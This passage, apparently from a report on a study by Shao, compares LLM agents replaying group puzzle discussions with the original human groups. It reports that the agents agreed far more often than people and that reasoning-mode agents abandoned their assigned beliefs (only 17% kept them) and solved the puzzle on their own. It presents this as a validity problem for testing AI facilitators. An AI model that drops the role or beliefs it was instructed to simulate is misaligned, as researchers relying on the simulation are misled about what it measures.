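If silent members are included, one person who answered at the start and then lost interest can keep a group from counting as unanimous. This hardly affects the agents, because only 0.2% of them stayed silent. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. Agents replaying those groups reached full agreement 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, 34 and 44 percentage points more often than the people did. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the comparison based on submitted answers gives almost the same gaps.

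Chat-mode agents reached most of their agreement, both right and wrong, by talking. When they couldn't see one another's messages, full agreement on the original puzzle fell from 87% to 31%, and agreement on wrong cards fell from 32% to 5%. But in reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed without seeing any messages, always on the right cards. Those agents were apparently solving the puzzle themselves instead of reasoning from the beliefs Shao had given them. Only 17% of them kept their assigned belief throughout the discussion.

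These differences would distort a trial of an AI facilitator. A facilitator that helps people by drawing out quiet members would have almost nothing to do in a group where every agent talks. One that raises agreement among people from 51% to 70% could show no effect on agents that already agree 96% of the time. And if agents know the answer before they start, a trial can't show whether the facilitator helped the group find it.

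Researchers can't correct simulated results by subtracting a standard amount of agreement, because AI agents don't always converge more than people do. In a small further test, Shao used agents to replay five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents moved less from their starting opinions than the students had, and their views converged less.
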